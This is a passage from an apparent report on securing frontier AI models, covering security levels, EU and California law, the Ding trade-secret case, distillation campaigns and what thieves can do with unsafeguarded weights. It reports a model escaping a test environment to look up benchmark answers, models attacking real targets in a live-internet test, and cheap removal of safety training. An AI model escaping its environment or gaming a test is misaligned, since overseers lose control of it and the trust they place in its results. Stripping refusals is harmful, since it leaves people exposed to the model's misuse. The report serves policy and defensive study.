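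The timetable may be too slow. The draft is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, and it quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. Counting from early 2026, that would happen in 2027 or early 2028, before the Task Force's own target. A developer would have even less time if it discovered after training that a model was far stronger than expected. Switching to SL5 could then take up to six months even with everything prepared, and several years if work on the buildings had not started.

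### What isolation would cost

Stronger protection slows model development. The changes Rosen considers necessary include cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, and she accepts that these could delay development. Developers now often spread a training run over several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues say this might become impossible, or have to work very differently, if large transfers between enclaves had to go by disk. As a speculative example, they suggest that sites could exchange updates once a day.

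Their main answer to the cost is that the most secure models would earn money differently. Once a model can do AI research, its owner may gain more from using it internally than from selling access to it, and an isolated network does less damage to a business with few outside customers. This argument makes sense for a model like Model 2, but it is less convincing for a company that needs the revenue from its best public model to pay for the next one. A company that accepted the delay alone could also fall behind its competitors.

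Safety researchers would lose time too. Studying how a model works internally requires direct access to its weights, so they would have to work inside an enclave and wait for approval of every new piece of code. Outsiders would find it harder to take part. In early 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has repaired. Rules that excluded such people would remove one way of finding weaknesses in a company's security.

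In July 2026, AISI ran another test that an isolated network would not allow, giving several models access to the live internet with some of their usual safeguards removed. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Isolation would have prevented the attacks, but the testers would then have had to discover this behaviour in a simulation, where models increasingly recognise that they are being tested.

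Companies can avoid some of these drawbacks. RAND favours interfaces that let people work with a model without being able to copy it, which is enough for many safety experiments. A company could also apply the strictest rules only to its few most dangerous models. Much of SL3 and some of SL4 would be even less disruptive, since keeping fewer copies of the weights and removing unnecessary access slows research only a little. These measures would not stop a state's best operation, but they would make theft much harder for less capable attackers.

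Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, thinks the companies spend too little on security given the dangers they describe. She told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would reduce the disadvantage of spending more on security before competitors do, because competitors under the same law would bear the same costs.

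### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

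The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. A company that signs it must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others it expects. It must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, and report a theft to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still satisfy the Act by other means.

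The code leaves each company a lot of room to choose its own goal. But a developer that recruits former spies to counter foreign espionage would struggle to argue that it does not expect state attackers. The code also explicitly mentions insiders, which may become awkward for Anthropic, whose own goal covers ordinary insiders but excludes sophisticated ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with modest defences can comply if it describes them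 accurately.

SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied a model and nobody had yet been killed or injured, this rule would not require the developer to tell California. Authorities could then miss the weeks when a warning would most help hospitals, banks and software companies.

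Both laws use training compute to identify the models that need protection, but this test is becoming less reliable. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the Californian threshold. The group with eight chips could use about 10²³ FLOP a year, a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the Californian one. If it found by chance a method that made its model dangerous, neither law would automatically require it to secure the weights.

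## Theft of know-how: insiders, leaks and copying from a model's answers

A company could keep its model's weights secure and still lose control of the knowledge that went into them. Employees can take that knowledge elsewhere, and outsiders can recover part of what a model has learned by asking it millions of questions.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

Limits on outbound traffic do almost nothing to stop the theft of ideas. A 2-terabyte weights file takes 18.5 days to send over a 10-megabit-per-second connection, but a two-page description of a training method, at about 5,000 bytes, would take 0.004 seconds. A researcher could also remember the method.

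In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extend RAND's work on model weights to algorithmic insights. They point out that one training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, so a company has to protect all three. The most valuable ideas can be among the easiest to steal. Experts told RAND that something like the attention mechanism, the central idea of the Transformer, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Outsiders can work out other ideas from the product. When one company released a reasoning model, for example, its competitors learned that such models were possible.

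A stolen idea takes longer to use than stolen weights, because turning it into a model requires chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief who lacks these could sell the idea to someone who has them. But an idea can improve every model its new owner trains from then on, while a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret. If n people know it and each has an independent chance q of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one does is

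P(leak) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that it leaks is then 2 percent if 20 people know it and 39 percent if 500 do. A careless answer after a conference talk can give it away, so none of them has to be a spy.

### Dividing knowledge among staff

RAND consulted 20 experts in AI research and security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged which attackers could use each attack route and whether the proposed defences would stop them. RAND then compared the two sets of judgements to find security levels that were too weak or needlessly strict.

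The final list has 44 routes of attack, six of which were not in the earlier study of weights. The new ones include exploiting former employees, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning spying that works through people. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. The scores are rough because they combine yes-or-no answers from a small group, but these are ordinary weaknesses that take little skill to exploit.

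RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing sensitive knowledge so that people learn only what their work requires. This reduces n in the formula and limits how much any one person can give away. RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five classes of attacker as its scale for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

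| Level | How the company divides knowledge | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Private AI systems for internal tests, monitoring of important computers |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with membership lists and code words | No personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff |
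| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart | Soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, compulsory holidays |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government-style vetting, no remote work, housing on site |

The first two levels require little, and the third starts to get in the way of ordinary work. The top two would change what it is like to be a researcher. At ISL4, staff would have to report certain relationships and submit their social media posts for review. They would also have to take holidays, because a colleague covering for them might notice something wrong. At ISL5, a researcher whose idea combined two sensitive projects could not work on both. Some of these measures need government help and years of construction.

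Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded buildings, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. Supporters of strict security accepted that it was expensive, and critics accepted that states were a real threat. If competitors are likely to find an idea on their own within months, years of building work would be hard to justify for that idea alone, though the same building would protect later ones. Strict limits on who knows about a new method would also leave fewer people able to notice that it was dangerous.

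### The engineer who copied Google's chip secrets

The best-documented insider case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents did not contain a model's weights, but they described Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a network card that lets the chips communicate quickly.

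While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then founded his own AI company in China. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he also claimed to be one of ten people in the world who could do it. Prosecutors said he asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China. Google locked him out of its network in late 2023, after learning that he had presented his company to potential investors at a public event in China.

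Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised the trade-secret counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which also requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. His lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, so Google had not treated them as secrets. They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

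On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions but let the seven theft convictions stand. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved the link to the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. The judge thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had hoped to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

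On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four others, including an investment firm that backs Chinese start-ups (VOA, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

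Ding had the documents for about a year and a half before Google cut off his access, and he drew attention to himself by advertising his plans. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A more careful thief might have gone unnoticed for longer. But the case provides little evidence of how much stolen know-how helps, because the trial did not show that anyone had built anything with it. Chip designs are also of limited use to someone who cannot get the chips made.

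### How distillation works

Distillation lets an outsider copy some of a model's abilities without an accomplice in the company that built it. The outsider writes or collects a large set of questions, sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and discards the bad answers. The outsider then trains a weaker model, called the student, to reproduce the rest.

The last step resembles pre-training, except that the teacher wrote the text. At each point in an answer, the teacher gives every possible next word i a probability qᵢ, and the student gives it pᵢ. Training reduces the student's error,

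error = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 70 percent to "rose", 25 percent to "climbed" and 5 percent to other words. The teacher's owner can train the student on all of these probabilities. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher produced, perhaps "rose", so the error has a single term, −log p for that word. Outsiders therefore learn less from each answer and need more of them.

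Answers that include the teacher model's reasoning are especially valuable because they show the student how to reach a solution. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and many of the copiers it caught in 2026 were trying to recover the original.

Companies routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google makes its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models this way, and that academics commonly distil companies' models for research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" only for large, covert campaigns to copy a model without permission, usually through fraudulent accounts.

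Distillation gives the copier a model with some of the teacher's skills, but not the teacher's weights, training data or training code. The copied skills can extend beyond the subjects of the questions. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied answers contained little about either. The company has a commercial interest in presenting copying as dangerous, but the finding is plausible, since Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking computers also grew out of general ability in coding and reasoning.

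A copier gets none of Anthropic's filters or monitoring, just like someone who steals the weights. The student model could learn the teacher's trained refusals if the copier included enough examples, but someone who collects a million answers about programming will collect few refusals. Unless the copier adds its own safeguards, the student may gain much of the teacher's skill but rarely refuse harmful requests.

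### The campaigns of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had detected and stopped further copying campaigns by seven Chinese companies since its first disclosure in February. It gave totals for five of them. These totals cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, so the daily averages in the last column make a fairer comparison.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
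|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and says the answers helped train the company's Qwen models. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' questions to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and some sent sensitive material, including passwords for a Russian government database.

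These counts differ from the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Moonshot may have kept only some of the answers it passed to customers. But the counts also omit conversations that companies bought from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning about distillation that month. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic had named all of these companies except StepFun. The warning may not be independent confirmation of Anthropic's findings, since Anthropic shares them with the authorities.

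The warning is wrong on at least one detail. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions.

China rejects the accusations. After the White House made a similar claim in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers responded to an earlier accusation in *Nature*, saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages used to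 train R1's base model probably contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Defences have had some effect. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, gave up because the safeguards degraded its results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Strong safeguards at one company may therefore just send copiers to a competitor. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, but a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. Conversations that resellers have already recorded are even harder to protect.

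### How far copying can go

If each exchange contains 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's total comes to

151,000,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens

A company cannot build a leading model from this many copied answers alone, because initial training takes trillions of tokens. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, and the copied answers would amount to about 0.4 percent of that. Even if the answers were long programming sessions, which might average 10,000 tokens each, the share would be about 4 percent.

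But it is a lot of material for post-training. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to make smaller open-weight models much better at mathematics and programming. Alibaba's total is almost 190 times as many. Anthropic found in its own research that far fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected could produce significant gains. Copying can therefore greatly improve an existing model.

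Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each of a model's weights. Training a student model with 30 billion weights on all of Alibaba's copied answers would take 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹¹) = 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, which the group with eight chips could manage in about 14 weeks. Pre-training the same model on 36 trillion tokens would take the group 65 years, so it would have to start from an open-weight model. A weak starting model would limit how much the student could learn.

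The three agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is better evidence of how hard the companies tried than of how much they gained. A company that copies still needs chips and engineers. The $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3 leaves out the cost of copied data, as the agencies point out, but it also leaves out earlier experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

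Copying has not closed the gap between Chinese models and the leading American ones. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Copiers have to wait until they can query a new model, and Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which is not open to the public. But nobody knows how large the gap would be without copying.

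### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-studied case of a state stealing a rival's technical knowledge. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, more than four years later. The Americans had taken about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project in 1942 to their first test.

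A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that Fuchs and other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies that they saved it two or three years. Soviet physicists were able to design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was about half as heavy as the copy and twice as powerful.

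The spies could not supply uranium. The Soviet Union had mined very little of it by 1945, and had to build mines, reactors and chemical plants before it could make a bomb of any design. Soviet troops found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, estimated that this alone had saved about a year. Secrecy also made the spies' information less useful. Only Kurchatov and a few others could see it, and they had to guard against deliberate deception, so other scientists repeated much of the work.

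The Americans also divided secret work into compartments. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their jobs required. But Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on open discussion inside the laboratory because he thought the work would go faster. That openness helped Fuchs learn secrets, but it also helped the scientists finish the bomb in three years.

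Stolen ideas may save more time in AI than they did with the atomic bomb. A better training method directly reduces the compute a developer needs, whereas the Soviet Union still needed reactors after Fuchs described the bomb. If training efficiency triples each year, a thief who stole two years of new methods could train the same model with a ninth of the compute.

There is also less time to gain from theft. A company that is seven months behind can gain at most seven months, however much it steals. The bomb design of 1945 stayed useful for years, but AI methods and models go out of date quickly. Anyone who relies on stealing them has to keep stealing, and each theft gives the victim another chance to notice.

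## What someone can do with a powerful model that lacks safeguards

To benefit from stealing a model, a thief has to find hardware to run it, get it to follow instructions, and have a purpose that an ordinary paying customer could not pursue. Open-weight models provide the best evidence on how hard this is, because anyone who downloads one is in nearly the same position as a thief.

### Which safeguards survive

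Someone running a stolen copy of a model is not subject to the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans, and the developer can't update that copy. If Anthropic finds a weakness in Claude's safeguards, it can fix the version that customers use, but a stolen copy keeps the weakness. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that developers permanently lose these options once they publish a model's weights.

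When a model file is copied, only two kinds of protection remain: the model's trained refusals and the gaps in its knowledge where the developer left material out of the training data.

Trained refusals give little protection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety training often puts a "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used a single graphics chip and less than $200 to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion weights. The largest open-weight models now have about 40 times as many. Even if the cost rose in proportion, it would be about $8,000, which is very little for anyone capable of stealing a leading model.

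Some models need less work than that. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals with very little effort. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

People can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that further training for a harmless purpose can make a model less safe, and that standard tests often miss the change. A thief who adapts a stolen model to a new task may therefore make it behave in harmful ways that even the thief didn't want.

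### Running one copy or thousands

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips, so the size of the file sets the minimum hardware:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1 terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, and one server can hold eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. That leaves 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

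Some models need more hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would almost completely fill 20 chips, so in practice someone would use three servers with 24 chips in total. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but all 896 have to be in memory. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality.

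Eight H100 chips rent for about $24 an hour. The newer H200s cost somewhat more, but the H100 rate gives a rough idea of what different projects would cost.

| Project | Copies of the model | Chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a trillion-weight model | 1 | 8 | $24 |
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 1 | 24 | $73 |
| 10,000 agents, 50 to each copy of a trillion-weight model | 200 | 1,600 | $4,900 |
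| 10,000 agents, each with its own copy | 10,000 | 80,000 | $243,000 |

A server can work on many conversations at once, so having agents share copies of the model is more realistic than giving each agent its own. The figure of 50 agents per copy is a guess, since the real number depends on how much text each agent handles. Running 10,000 agents for a year would cost about $43 million with shared copies and more than $2 billion with separate ones.

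A single copy is enough to search a program for flaws, write an exploit, plan a fraud or answer questions about a weapon. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' listed prices, an attempt of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a criminal using V4-Pro can afford many failed attempts.

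Other harms require the model to do a large amount of work, which would take many chips. Examples include replacing a large company's research staff, reading a whole country's messages, and holding long conversations with a million fraud victims. Anyone with 80,000 chips is almost certainly a state or a very large company.

### How far open-weight models trail

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag by finding when a closed model had first reached its score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models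 had been two to six months behind when they came out.

Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months on Epoch AI's index and 4.4 months by the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla favours open models, but AISI, which has no product to promote, found in July a gap of 4 to 7 months in cyber ability.

A few months can make a large practical difference. In April, Mythos Preview was the only model that could complete UK AISI's simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts in July, just before Moonshot published the weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. AISI and CAISI also tested it on 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw into an exploit. It never gained full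 control of the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

The simulated network has no active defenders, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's one success therefore shows that it can attack small, weakly defended organisations once it has access to their networks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3's successor had matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest of the three.

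### The record of misuse

Open-weight models have given millions of people something close to what a thief would get, and Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of them by July 2025. This is good evidence about the models available then, but much weaker evidence about models that can carry out a whole network attack, which nobody could download until a year later.

Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI for smaller harms such as scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, though there is little systematic data on how often this happens. AI companies have also found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in real cyberattacks.

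Companies can see misuse on their own services far more easily than misuse of a model running on a private server, so the documented cases will tend to involve closed models, even if open-weight models do just as much harm. Licences don't solve the problem of misuse. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

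### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Because refusals are easy to undo, some developers try to prevent a model from learning dangerous things. A stolen copy would have the same gaps in its knowledge.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data, which a model sees between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept general programming tasks. It then tested the released model, and a version trained with the security material and tasks, on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose.

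The version with the security data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 percent, and the predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent. Removing the security data therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count.

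An attacker could make up some of that loss by trying more often. Suppose that all the tasks are equally hard and that each attempt is independent. A success rate of 81 percent over three attempts then means

1 − 0.19^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

or 43 percent per attempt, compared with 54 percent for the version with the security data. Four or five attempts with the released model would do about as well as three with the other. In practice the failures probably cluster on the hardest tasks, where trying again helps less.

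Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That rule would allow an open-weight model to be nearly as dangerous as the best closed one. If every developer followed it, the hacking ability available to everyone would still rise as fast as that of the leading models, but with a delay.

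Filtering training data has worked better against factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text related to biological threats, then measured the effect with stand-in questions about biology. The filter took less than 1 percent of the training compute. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of material the filter had removed.

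That is a much stronger result than anyone has obtained with refusals, but the attack was cheap. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed would need about nine hours, at a cost of roughly $26. The experiment does not show how the models would hold up against a state willing to spend millions.

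Newer methods may make dangerous knowledge harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from training data works better than removing whole documents, and that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The researchers warn that this trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slip through the filter. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training a model to suppress a subject during pre-training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The largest model in their reported comparisons had only 1 billion weights.

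Specialised biology models also rely on filtering. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out data on many viruses, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research had not tested how well such filtering withstands tampering.

Moonshot's weaker result probably has two causes. First, hacking skill comes with general coding skill, so a developer cannot remove one without damaging the other, whereas detailed facts about a pathogen appear in a fairly small set of texts. Second, Moonshot started from a model that was already trained. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security.

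Filtering also has a commercial cost, because security teams and medical researchers want the knowledge it removes. A company could keep a second, unfiltered model for trusted customers, but thieves would then go after that one.

### Misuse, loss of control and a faster race

Deliberate misuse takes the fewest resources, since it needs only one server and one person who wants to do harm. But the stolen model must let that person do something they couldn't already do with an open-weight model, and they still have to carry out the rest of the plan. Someone with good advice on biological weapons still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, while an exploit is ready to use once the model has written it. Cyberattacks are therefore the harm most likely to follow quickly from a theft.

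A model could also do harm that its holder never intended. In a small example that Constantin says drew scrutiny in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, apparently only to get a good score. A stronger model pursuing a larger goal in the same way could do serious damage, and a thief would struggle to stop it without the developer's monitoring systems and staff who know how the model tends to fail. The thief may also have weakened the model's training against misconduct to remove its refusals. Running on a single server would limit what an uncontrolled model could do, unless it was good enough at hacking to take over other people's computers.

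The theft of a model could speed up a race between states even if nobody misused the model and it worked perfectly. Suppose one country's developers are six months ahead and plan to spend three of those months on testing. If a rival government steals their model, or they merely suspect that it has, they may decide they no longer have time for the testing. A rival would need a large number of chips to get much economic or military benefit from the model, and states are the thieves most likely to have them.

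Security experts take this danger seriously. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what would improve AI security most. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first in importance. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security, but this ranking does little to promote their products because deterrence is a job for governments.

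### What limits a thief

A stolen model falls behind as its developer releases better ones, and so does a published model. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. If someone had stolen Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it came out, anyone could have downloaded a model with the same overall score 64 days later. Raschka counts only from public release, so a thief who stole a model before then would have a longer advantage.

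Ageing matters most to a state that wants to keep up with its rivals, and much less to a criminal who attacks old software.

A shortage of chips limits how many copies a thief can run, but will rarely stop them from running one. Even large Chinese developers have trouble getting the best hardware. According to Constantin, the White House accused Moonshot in July of using Nvidia chips that American rules ban it from having.

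The thief also lacks the developer's staff and tools. Running a model takes software that matches its design, and a thief may have to write it without documentation. To work as an agent, the model also needs software that lets it use a computer and keep track of a long task. Someone else can supply that software. Maier notes that Moonshot ran most of its own tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

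Improving the model is harder. Moonshot took about three months to get from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, and the score on its hacking test rose from 33.3 to 81 percent even with the security data removed. The improvement took a large amount of compute, training tasks in hundreds of fields, and engineers who knew the system. Someone with only a copy of Kimi K3 would still have had a model that scored 33.3 percent. A stronger stolen model could do part of the engineers' work, including writing the software it needs to run, so a lack of staff will hold thieves back less as models improve.

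## Restricting who may use the strongest models

Under controlled access, a developer lets people use a strong model without giving them its weights. Users send requests over the internet to servers the developer controls, and receive only the model's answers. The developer checks who its users are, filters their requests and the model's answers, keeps logs, and closes the accounts of people who break the rules. These measures still apply to someone who gets hold of an account, but not to a thief who copies the weights.

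Developers can use logs to find misuse that filters miss. A weapons project or an attack on a company may consist of many requests that each look harmless. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this is one reason Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. The company has also seen criminals take over customers' accounts and use Claude to attack those customers' systems. It noticed several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

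### How the idea developed

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had released their own full-sized copy. Staged release gave the public nine months to prepare, but OpenAI could not take back a version once it was published, and the delay would last only until somebody else built an equivalent model.

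In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers should control how people interact with an AI system, so that they can use it without being able to modify or copy it. A developer can then give some users more freedom than others, and change those permissions later.

### Project Glasswing

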